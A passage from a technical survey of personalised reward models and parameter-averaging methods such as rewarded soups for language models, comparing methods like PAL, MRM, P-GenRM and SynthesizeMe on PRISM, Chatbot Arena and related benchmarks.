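The first term comes from learning the shared parts. If D is 512, D² is about 262,000, so the guarantee means little without hundreds of thousands of training users. The second term comes from placing the new user, and it depends on the number of prototypes, K, but not on D. The number of comparisons needed from each training user also grows with K, whereas in an earlier analysis without prototypes it grew with D.

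The main language experiment had ten training raters and used the Reddit posts and summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, relabelled so that some raters always preferred the longer summary and the others the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each of 31 new raters, the large PAL-B predicted 91.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 92.8% for the training raters. Ordinary DPO reached 55.4%. A personalised form of DPO reached 91% on the training raters but only 55% on new ones, because it gives every new user the same average profile.

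This was an easy test of personalisation, because PAL only had to work out which of two known types each person belonged to. Going from 10 comparisons to 100 raised PAL's accuracy by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues argue that existing datasets understate how much people differ. The original Reddit project kept only labellers who agreed well enough with the researchers. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, raters who judged the same pairs agreed on 94% of them.

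### A better starting point for w

With only a few comparisons, the mixing weights that fit best may reflect chance variation in the user's answers. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which learns a common starting point, w₀, and adjusts each user's weights only slightly from it.

Training imitates the arrival of new users. MRM takes a training user and sets aside 10% of that person's comparisons. Starting from w₀, it takes one gradient step on this small part:

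w_user = w₀ − α × gradient of the user's loss at w₀,

where α is the step size. It then measures how well w_user predicts the other 90% of the comparisons, and adjusts both w₀ and the shared functions to reduce that loss. Training thus favours a starting point from which one step is enough, not one that already suits the average user. In the earlier example, a step from w = 0.5 with α = 0.1 would give about 0.55, so the three answers would count for less than in a full fit.

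MRM also gives more weight to users whose preferences it fits poorly. It multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss in the current batch and γ is 0.5. A loss 0.5 above the median is multiplied by 0.73, and a loss 0.5 below it by 0.27. The main experiments used batches of two users, so each update gave more weight to the user with the higher loss.

Cai and colleagues tested both ideas on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated live conversations with language models. For users absent from training, MRM's accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 64.5% without the extra attention and 63.1% without the learned starting point. For the tenth of these users with the lowest accuracy, the three figures were 37.9%, 37.2% and 36.1%. The extra attention helped very little. Some of these low scores must be due to chance, since a typical user had only about three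 conversations in the test set.

### Results with real raters

Three groups have tested these methods on PRISM and on the original Reddit labels. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for users who were absent from training. In the first two studies, each new user supplied about three conversations' worth of comparisons on PRISM and 50 comparisons on Reddit. All three studies used 150 comparisons from each training user on Reddit. The third study, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), introduced VRF.

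| Method | PRISM, Bose | PRISM, Cai | PRISM, Lee | Reddit, Bose | Reddit, Cai | Reddit, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 68.2 | 60.4 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 56.7 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| MRM | – | 64.9 | – | – | 69.5 | – |
| VRF | – | – | 61.6 | – | – | 62.4 |

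The studies used different base models, so each method is best compared with the shared reward in the same column. LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappeared in two reruns by other groups, where it did slightly worse than a shared reward. MRM beats the shared reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on Reddit. With a newer base model, it reached 65.2% and 69.8%, but most of the methods it was compared with used the older one.

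Another result from Cai and colleagues suggests that these datasets contain little information about users' individual preferences. MRM improved only slightly when it went from one shared function to two, and adding more didn't help further. With one function, a positive mixing number only scales the reward, so all users with positive numbers rank responses identically. If tastes varied widely and a few comparisons revealed them, a second function should have helped much more. MRM does much better when users are designed to disagree, as on UF-P-2, where it beat a shared reward by about 20 points.

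A factorised model can fail even when its central assumption is true, as it is for PersonalLLM's simulated users, who are mixtures of shared rewards. In Bose and colleagues' test on the most varied version, LoRe reached 93.3% accuracy with nine comparisons from each new user, against 86.4% for a shared reward. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test, LoRe reached 88.6% and the shared reward 90.5%. PReF scored 94.4% on training users but 81.1% on new ones. These accuracies are far above those in Wang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that each pair in Bose and colleagues' version compared a user's favourite of eight responses with the least favourite.

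The weak point in these reruns seems to be estimating w for a new user, the step MRM tries to improve. For the same step, VRF uses an encoder, as VPL does, to turn a user's comparisons into a distribution. It then sets the mixing numbers by how close this distribution is to each of several learned prototypes. VRF reached 95.1% on new PersonalLLM users and took 0.6 milliseconds to place a user, compared with 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

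### Mixing numbers as trade-off weights

The formula for r_user is the weighted sum used to balance known objectives. The r_k take the place of reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and w takes the place of the trade-off weights. Putting the sum into the exact solution for a tuned policy gives

π_user(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

A method that can approximate this policy for any trade-off weights can therefore serve any user whose w is known, without training a model for them. Bose and colleagues make this connection explicit. LoRe learns the reward models from comparisons and infers the balance from a user's choices, whereas trade-off methods usually assume that the reward models are given and that users can state the balance they want.

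PAL and LoRe already produce non-negative mixing weights that sum to one. PReF and MRM don't, but their weights can be converted. If w is (1.5, −0.5), reversing the sign of the second reward function gives (1.5, 0.5), and dividing by the total, 2, gives trade-off weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The trade-off method must be able to optimise the reversed function. Halving β offsets the division and leaves the policy unchanged, so the size of w controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. This is awkward because, as with VPL, a large reward may only mean that the user answered consistently.

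*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) applies the connection using known reward functions. It infers a user's or group's trade-off weights from pairwise choices and uses them as coefficients for combining the parameters of models, each tuned to one reward. PReF keeps the language model's parameters fixed and uses the user's reward to guide or select the model's responses. Cai and colleagues tested only how well MRM predicts choices, so it is unknown whether its small gains would lead to better text.

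### Tastes that a fixed mix cannot describe

The learned functions may not correspond to traits a person would recognize. Suppose we replace the functions for detail and warmth with their sum and their difference. The user with mixing numbers 0.61 and 0.39 now has 0.5 and 0.11, but every prediction stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that infinitely many such changes are possible, so the comparisons alone can't determine which functions are the real ones. When they asked GPT-4 to describe the responses that scored highest and lowest along each main direction, it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", close to the traits they had given their simulated users, though real users' tastes may not separate as clearly. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and aims to make differences between users easier to interpret.

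Being unable to interpret the reward functions doesn't affect predictions, but it makes it hard to give users a control they can understand, and it complicates safety. A developer can hold the weight of a known harmlessness reward constant, but a learned function might mix harmlessness with formality, so that a user who likes casual answers also gets less harmless ones. MRM has no safeguard against this, and Cai and colleagues suggest adding a shared safety model.

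A second problem is that w stays the same for every prompt. The shared functions do see the prompt, so one of them can reward detail in programming answers and brevity in conversation if many people share that preference. But some people will want detail about medicine and brevity about cooking, and others the reverse. Covering every such combination takes more functions, and so more numbers to estimate from the same few answers. PAL-B also keeps each user's mix fixed, although its prototypes vary with the prompt. Lee and colleagues leave a prompt-dependent w to future work.

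Some users have preferences that no mix of the shared functions can express. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't generalise to someone who falls outside the region spanned by its prototypes. If the functions are for detail and warmth, a user who dislikes warmth needs a negative mixing number, which PReF allows but PAL and LoRe do not. None of the three can represent a user who cares only about whether an answer cites its sources, unless citing sources correlates with detail or warmth. More comparisons from that user wouldn't fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the wrong mix more precise.

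The remedy is to learn the functions from a wider range of people. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use the same weighted sum and study how far a model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, their bound on this difference never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater supplies. The bound does shrink to zero as the number of raters grows, and for a fixed total number of comparisons it is lowest when each one comes from a newly drawn rater. But a factorised model needs more than one comparison per rater, because a single comparison gives very little information about that rater's mixing weights. Once each rater has answered enough questions to estimate those weights, the bound is a reason to recruit more people.

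## Written user profiles and tests against human ratings

PAL, LoRe and MRM describe a user with numbers that the user can't read or correct. Other methods describe the user in words, for instance as someone who likes short answers and dislikes hedging, and a language model uses this profile to predict which of two responses the user would choose. People can read these profiles, and they work with any model that accepts text. It is harder to establish whether they predict real people's choices, because much of the evidence comes from invented users or from ratings by someone other than the user.

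### A persona inferred from past choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a user's past comparisons between answers, often only 5 to 15. These comparisons don't include the user's reasons. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may like brevity, or may have spotted a mistake in the longer one. SynthesizeMe therefore generates possible reasons and keeps those that help predict the user's other choices.

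SynthesizeMe first shows a language model one of the user's past questions with both responses, and asks it to explain which the user might prefer and why, then to guess. It discards explanations that lead to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts held-out choices. A single call to the language model then turns those explanations into a persona. Finally, SynthesizeMe runs the first step again with the persona in the prompt to find the past comparisons that are most useful as examples. The persona and the examples go into the prompt of a judge, a language model asked to say which of two responses this user would prefer.

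To test this, Ryan and colleagues compiled PersonalRewardBench from the choices of real people. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better response, and 723 participants in PRISM. The PRISM participants answered a survey about themselves, then held five or six conversations, many of them about values or controversial subjects. At each turn they rated several responses from 1 to 100, and Ryan and colleagues converted these ratings into pairs. From both sources they kept only users with at least five pairs, questions that GPT-4o-mini considered suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. The last filter removes the easy pairs, so even good methods have low scores.

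The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for a Llama 3.3 70B judge.

| In the judge's prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Demographic details | – | 53.9 |
| Persona only | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Past examples only | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Persona and past examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |

With this model, the whole improvement comes from the past examples. The persona seems to help a smaller judge more. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1% with examples alone and 61.6% with the full method, which used persona-writing instructions tuned on the 70B model. However, the 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena are about ±4 points.

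A readable profile must also describe the user accurately. At the start of PRISM, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare these statements with the personas. Personas written by the 70B model matched the right participant's statement in 56.1% of cases and a randomly chosen participant's in 46 to 47%, which suggests that much of their content would suit almost anyone.

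A shared reward model is a strong baseline here too. The 70B version, fine-tuned on the remaining choices from the same two sources with no information about the user, reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, far above any of the judges in the table. Including SynthesizeMe's prompts in its training and test data raised these scores to 72.2% and 64.0%, but the increases are within the margin of error.

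### Criteria written for each question

A single persona, like fixed mixing numbers, has the weakness that it stays the same for every question. In *P-GenRM* (presented at ICLR), Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes a new persona and new scoring criteria for each question before it scores the responses. In one example, a user asks for music recommendations, and the criteria give 30 of 100 points to helpful, specific suggestions and 10 to creativity. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the criteria omit creativity and give 15 points to philosophical openness.

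P-GenRM's training has three stages. In the first, OpenAI's o3 model uses a user's past choices and stated wishes to write a persona, criteria and scores, and P-GenRM learns to imitate the examples that pass filtering. This stage alone raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.4% to 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.0% to 57.1% on PRISM.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, and it prepares the model for users who have never said what they want. The model sees only a few past choices and has to infer the rest. It writes several evaluations of the same pair, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely. The reward is

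0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness.

Correctness is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's explicit preferences, which P-GenRM is not shown. If the user never stated any, a language model infers them from the user's history. Faulty formatting lowers the reward by 0.1. Accuracy rose to 71.1% and 63.8%. It was about one point lower without the coverage term and two to three points lower without the correctness term.

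The third stage gradually increases the share of difficult pairs and drops the coverage term, to give the model more freedom in how it reaches the right verdict. This brought accuracy to 72.7% and 65.3%.

At test time, P-GenRM can evaluate the same pair several times, each time with a fresh reading of the user, and can also ask what similar users would think. To find them, Zhang, Lin and colleagues turn the written profiles into vectors, group these into 50 clusters and adjust each cluster's centre until it helps to predict its members' choices. A new user joins the nearest cluster, and P-GenRM scores the responses again using the histories of the closest members. The final score of a response is

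average over m readings of the user + average over n similar users.

The formula adds two averages, so the similar users together count as much as the user does, whatever m and n are. The P-GenRM paper reports these results on PersonalRewardBench with 8B models. The standard errors are around two points on Chatbot Arena and around one point or less on PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
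| Judge with no information about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Shared reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Shared reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, one reading | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 readings | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| P-GenRM, 32 readings | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| P-GenRM, 16 readings and 8 similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
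| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

P-GenRM beats the shared reward model by 5.5 and 2.0 points with one reading. The last row suggests that this advantage depends on the individual, since replacing the user's history with the histories of the eight most similar people lowers accuracy by six to eight points. At best, similar users can replace some extra readings of the user. Adding eight of them to 16 readings worked about as well as 32 readings of the user, but adding 16 lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly worse than a single reading.

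P-GenRM needs three past choices from each user. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that three is the minimum that can show a consistent pattern, but this hardly explains why a fourth did not improve accuracy. Writing out an evaluation is also slower than producing only a score, although the extra readings run in parallel. The Chatbot Arena test took 14 minutes with one reading and 23 minutes with 16 readings and eight similar users.

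They then used P-GenRM as the reward for training a policy, which most work on user-specific rewards does not do. Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's average rating for personalised quality from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the 3.16 of an untuned 70B model. However, the ratings came from three other language models, not from the users.

### A million invented users

A developer can also train the policy to respond according to a user's profile, without a reward model. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, did this with 1.3 million examples, each with a profile, a post, a preferred response and a rejected one. Their simpler method is DPO with the profile added to the prompt for both the policy and the reference model. The other method first translates the profile into directions on 90 dimensions, such as extraversion, need for autonomy or interest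 in cooking. It then gives the policy a short text listing only the dimensions on which the user has a clear preference.

The dataset's users are constructed, so it does not record the choices of a million people, despite the title. Over 90% of the data comes from Reddit, where many people reply to the same post. Li and colleagues took two contrasting replies and designated one as preferred. They then constructed a matching user by searching for other posts and comparisons that resembled the preferred reply and showed the same preference on at least one dimension. A language model wrote the user's description after seeing both replies and which one was designated as preferred.

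On test cases built in the same way, the simpler method identified the preferred reply 91.4% of the time from the written description, but only 58 to 60% of the time from the user's posts or past comparisons. The description was so informative because its author already knew the answer. The second method also reached 91.4% when given the correct directions on the 90 dimensions, compared with 71.1% when it had to infer them from the full profile. Inferring what the user wants is therefore harder than responding to a known preference.

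The trained models use the profile. When Li and colleagues reversed the preferences in both the profile and the test pair, their two models reversed their verdict in 37% and 51% of cases, while ordinary instruction-tuned models did so in 3 to 8%. But the simpler method's accuracy at predicting real people's preferences on PRISM fell from 76.7% after training on 7% of the examples to 68.2% after training on all of them.

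Tests with invented users overstate how well a method works for real people. Invented users have consistent tastes, because each taste follows from a written rule or description. Researchers also choose questions on which those tastes matter, and the dimensions of taste are often the ones the method was designed to find. A real person may be inconsistent, may have no view on most questions, and may care about something that nobody thought to measure.

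### Real questions with manufactured answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to real needs by starting from real questions. Unlike the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, it contains no choices that people actually made between responses. Its 2,830 questions come from people who posted them on the question-and-answer site StackExchange with a detailed account of what they needed. An earlier project had used language models to extract criteria from these accounts. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them, and a reward model should prefer the first.

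Five annotators divided the pairs between them and scored every response from 1 to 5, and a sixth person checked the revised responses. For meeting the user's criteria, the good responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the bad ones 1.4 to 1.5. The two were much closer on general quality, although the bad responses scored somewhat lower on helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0. Because the annotators scored separate parts of the dataset, we can't measure how much they would have agreed with each other.

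The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy on lifestyle questions, the highest in any of the three subject areas. Ma and colleagues gave it no information about the user, so this figure measures how often the response that suits the user also looks better to a judge without that information. When the same model received the user's actual criteria, its accuracy was 98 to 99%. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, most of the difficulty lies in working out what the user wants.

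General reward models became less accurate when Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the prompt. They did better when a separate model first used those questions to predict the criteria. Among reward models fine-tuned for the purpose, the profile improved 12 of 15 results with an 8B model but sometimes made results worse with a 3B model.

Some of the accuracy may also come from style. A simple classifier given only how often each response used words such as "the" and "of" picked the right response 61 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut, but many of the reward models scored between 60 and 70%.

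Ma and colleagues also tested whether a high score on the benchmark predicts a better policy. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and then to train that model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. Both are higher than for PersonalRewardBench, but with only six models such correlations easily arise by chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best policy with both methods. On arts questions, four of the six trained policies did worse than the model before this training. The training had no KL penalty, so over-optimisation is a likely cause.

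### Ratings by people other than the user

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used human raters to examine each step of personalisation on real chatbot conversations. Three raters, recruited through Prolific, first judged whether statements that a language model had extracted about each user were justified. They found problems 22 percentage points more often in statements from real conversations than in those from synthetic ones. Over half of the doubtful statements were overgeneralisations, such as inferring that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. In another case, the model inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years' experience in marketing.

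The raters then judged which statements should affect the answer to a new question. Each rater considered about 20% of them relevant, while five language models considered 40 to 60% relevant. Average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the humans, and 0.30 between models and humans. Agreement among several language-model judges is therefore weak evidence that their judgments match people's.

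In the last step, the models wrote one generic and one personalised response to each question, using only statements that most raters had considered relevant. The raters compared the two responses on 80 items, once for each relevant statement, giving 367 ratings per rater and 1,101 in total. In 54.6% of cases, the personalised response was no better than the generic one. The average human rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 is neutral, while the language-model judges gave averages from 3.4 to 4.0. Several judges favoured responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", but the human raters were indifferent to such remarks.

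Zhang, Liu and August also trained reward models on these ratings, and the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. The raters did not agree much with each other either, with a rank correlation of 0.325 and a weighted kappa of 0.310. If that correlation holds between every two raters, a fourth rater of the same kind would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect model of what the three have in common would reach about 0.77. The reward models therefore matched the ratings somewhat less well than a fourth rater would. They were small models with very little training data, and they learned a shared reward from the averaged ratings, so the result is weak evidence about how well VPL or P-GenRM would do.

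The three raters read a few statements about a user and imagined what that person would like, which is also the reward model's task. None of them was the user, so when they disagree, there is no way to tell who is right. Averaging their answers brings back the shared reward that personalisation was supposed to replace. Zhang, Liu and August conclude that, ideally, the user should be the judge. People may reward flattery, but a user's approval is at least direct evidence of what that person prefers.

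### Choices that reveal a difference

PRISM and Chatbot Arena do record people's own choices, but they are limited by the responses people can choose from. For example, when struggling with a loss, one user might prefer an answer that draws on their faith, while another might prefer a secular one. If every available answer is secular, their choices won't reveal this difference, however many comparisons they make.

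For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to express different values on two scales taken from research on values around the world. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models nearly all fell at the secular and self-expressive ends, a region that contains only 41% of the human scores. Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from the same model included a traditional one.

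PRISM's responses came from 21 models but were still too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried four standard ways of steering a model towards each end of the two scales. All four struggled with PRISM's responses but worked much better with responses from a single model that had been asked for four answers representing diverse values. That instruction raised the share of response sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. The similarity of PRISM's responses may partly explain why MRM and the other factorised methods gained so little on it. Tests on invented users exaggerate what personalisation can achieve, but a test can also miss real differences between people if the responses barely differ.

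They used the same instruction to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Many annotators took part in several conversations, which provides data for training user-specific reward models. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so researchers can see where tastes differ on the same choice. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in their own words, whereas SynthesizeMe has to infer these reasons.

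## Rewarded soups: averaging the parameters of specialised models

Once a user has stated their trade-off weights, or a method such as LoRe has inferred them, a model still has to produce text that fits them. The direct solution is to train a model on the weighted sum of the rewards. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) does this with reinforcement learning. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) does it without reinforcement learning, using comparisons between responses for one objective, with reward r₁, and a reward model for the other, r₂. If a policy is optimal for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the gap in r₁ between two responses equals the gap in the policy's implied reward, minus w₂ times the gap in r₂, all divided by w₁. MODPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons.

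Both methods fix the trade-off weights before training, so each new set of weights requires another run. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with 7-billion-parameter models, a MORLHF run takes 18 hours and a MODPO run takes 3. Covering the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Done one after another, the MORLHF runs would take about eight days for two objectives and two years for five.

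A coarser grid takes less compute but can leave out the model a user wants. In the earlier table of policies P, Q, R and T, Q has the highest weighted sum when the trade-off weight on helpfulness is 0.65, and P has the highest when it is 0.7. Harmlessness drops from 6 for Q to 2 for P, so a small change in preference can require a very different model.

### One training run per reward

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one copy of the model for each reward instead. Every copy starts from the same instruction-tuned model, and reinforcement learning tunes each on a different reward. To serve a user, the developer averages the copies, parameter by parameter:

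θ = Σ_i λ_i θ_i,

where θ_i stands for the parameters of the copy tuned on reward i. The merging coefficients λ_i are at least zero and sum to one. They apply to parameters, whereas trade-off weights apply to rewards, and the two need not be equal.

The developer can set λ equal to the user's trade-off weights, or try several values on sample prompts and keep whichever scores best. Neither option involves training, and the result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the copies. The name "rewarded soups" comes from "model soups", an earlier method that averages models trained for the same goal with different settings.

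A neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no general reason why the average of two good models should be good. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses. The first is that on every reward R_k, the averaged model scores at least as well as its ingredients do on average:

R_k(Σ_i λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i R_k(θ_i).

If a copy of the model trained for helpfulness scores 2 for harmlessness and a copy trained for harmlessness scores 9, a model with the average of their parameters must score at least 5.5. This condition is a version of linear mode connectivity, the finding that performance often stays high along the straight line between two sets of parameters.

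The second hypothesis is that the averages trace the Pareto front. If it holds, then for every user whose reward is a weighted sum of the R_i, some average is optimal. The first hypothesis can be true without the second, because retraining on the weighted sum might still beat every average.

Both hypotheses depend on the models being fine-tuned from the same starting parameters. Fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short distance, over which a network's output is nearly linear in its parameters. Averaging the parameters of two copies therefore has almost the same effect as averaging their outputs, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between them. In an image-captioning test, averaging the outputs did somewhat better, but it requires running both copies. Models trained from scratch end up far apart, and linear connectivity does not hold between them.

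Rame and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best parameters:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖².

These functions are concave, so the first hypothesis holds. For trade-off weights μ_i, setting the derivative of Σ_i μ_i R_i to zero shows that the best parameters are an average with λ_i proportional to μ_i η_i, so the second hypothesis also holds. If the trade-off weights are equal and one reward is three times as steep as the other, the best coefficients are 0.75 for the steeper reward and 0.25 for the other. Setting λ equal to the trade-off weights is correct only if the rewards are equally steep.

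In a real network, steepness also varies from one parameter to another, so no single λ is best for all of them. Suppose that each of two copies outscores the other by the same margin on the reward it was trained for, and that a user values the two rewards equally. If the rewards' steepness differs by at most a factor of 2 for any parameter, the best average falls short of the true optimum by at most 3% of that margin. If it differs by up to a factor of 10, the shortfall is at most 17%.

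### How close averaging comes to retraining

The main language tests used LLaMA-7B with small adapters, trained to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. Rame and colleagues define hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike in the convention given earlier. On Reuters news, averaging two copies gave 0.367 and repeated training on different weighted sums gave 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, and was about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit.

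On both datasets, the averaged models also scored above the straight line between the two copies' scores, as the first hypothesis requires. On news, averaging still worked after twice as much training, which might have pushed the copies' parameters too far apart to average well.

Support for the second hypothesis is more limited. Nobody knows the true Pareto front, so averaging can only be compared with the solutions that retraining found. The result also depends on how much the rewards conflict, and in the tests on assistant conversations, all the reward models judged the same thing, whether an answer was adequate. In image generation, averaging beat retraining when the two rewards were similar measures of beauty, but did worse when a third reward conflicted with image quality. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that averaging will probably do less well when rewards are fully opposed, because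 training then moves the copies' parameters further apart.

Evidence from image classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) merged pairs from 70 fine-tuned copies of one model. Merging improved performance more when fine-tuning had changed both copies in similar directions.

### Averaging styles for a user

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the same idea to users' style preferences. They trained six copies of Tulu-7B, one for each preference in three opposing pairs: answers a schoolchild could follow or answers for specialists, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. A user picks one preference from each pair and gets an average of the three matching copies, which allows eight combinations. Ten pairs would give 1,024 combinations but need only 20 copies.

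GPT-4 produced the training comparisons by judging responses on one preference at a time. Jang and colleagues then compared each pair of methods on 50 prompts for all eight combinations. The table gives average win rates in per cent, excluding ties. The jointly trained model is a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the desired one written in its prompt.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
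|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B without the preferences | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Jointly trained model | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the soups to the jointly trained model 53% of the time, but people did so only 44% of the time. The human judgements are better evidence because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, though the 24 crowdworkers judged on behalf of imagined users. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to choose which version of each trained policy to keep, which may have inflated the trained methods' results.

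Averaging has a clearer advantage when preferences change. After Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic tones, the soups needed only two more specialised copies, while the jointly trained model needed retraining on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the soups 59% of the time.

This is easier than balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, because the three preferences a user picks are mostly compatible, and no user asks for an average of concise and thorough.

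### When the best policy is not an average

Shi and colleagues proved that the second hypothesis can fail. Even with the usual KL penalty, the best policy for some networks and rewards is not among the parameter averages.

In their counterexample, a model chooses between three outputs, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β is 1. Reward i is 1 for output i and 0 for the others. The best policy for reward i gives output i a score of 1 and the others 0, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Each copy computes its scores in two layers. Copy i sends a signal through hidden neuron i, with one parameter of 1 leading into the neuron and another leading out. Averaging multiplies both parameters by λ_i, so output i gets a score of λ_i² instead of λ_i.

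For trade-off weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has scores of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t. To produce these scores, the coefficients λ_i would have to be their square roots, which add up to at least 1.39 (at t = 0). Merging coefficients must add up to 1, so no average is optimal, but the loss is modest. With λ equal to the trade-off weights, the average gives the third output a probability of 42%, compared with 45% for the best policy. It achieves about 87% of the best possible improvement over the reference model, counting both reward and KL penalty.

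Shi and colleagues' other example concerns attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model uses two parameter matrices, Q and K, to compute queries and keys, then multiplies these to get attention scores. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the scores, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged. But if we average a model with a copy that has both signs reversed, the averaged matrices are (1 − 2λ)Q and (1 − 2λ)K, so the attention scores are multiplied by (1 − 2λ)². At λ = 0.5 the scores are all zero and attention no longer distinguishes between tokens.

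Shi and colleagues tested this with two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. Averaging the parameters worked about as well as their own method, which combines the models' predictions. When they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, the averaged models scored noticeably lower, whereas such changes do not affect the combined predictions.

These examples show that the quality of an average depends on how each network's parameters are arranged, as well as on how the network behaves. They don't show that the problem arises in ordinary use. The theorem does not require the copies to stay close to a shared start, and in the counterexample they are far apart. There is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning to reverse whole matrices, and the unaltered T5 models merged well. Rame and colleagues' experiments show that averaging can come close to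 retraining when the copies share a start and the rewards are not too opposed. The experiments don't guarantee this for a new pair of rewards, so a developer has to test each case.

A more practical limit is that soups can fail with negative coefficients. Shi and colleagues tried to reverse a harmlessness reward by giving it a negative coefficient. With coefficients of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the merged model just repeated the word "Start". PReF and MRM can infer negative mixing numbers for a user, and serving that user with a soup would require another copy tuned on the reversed reward.

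### Later merging methods

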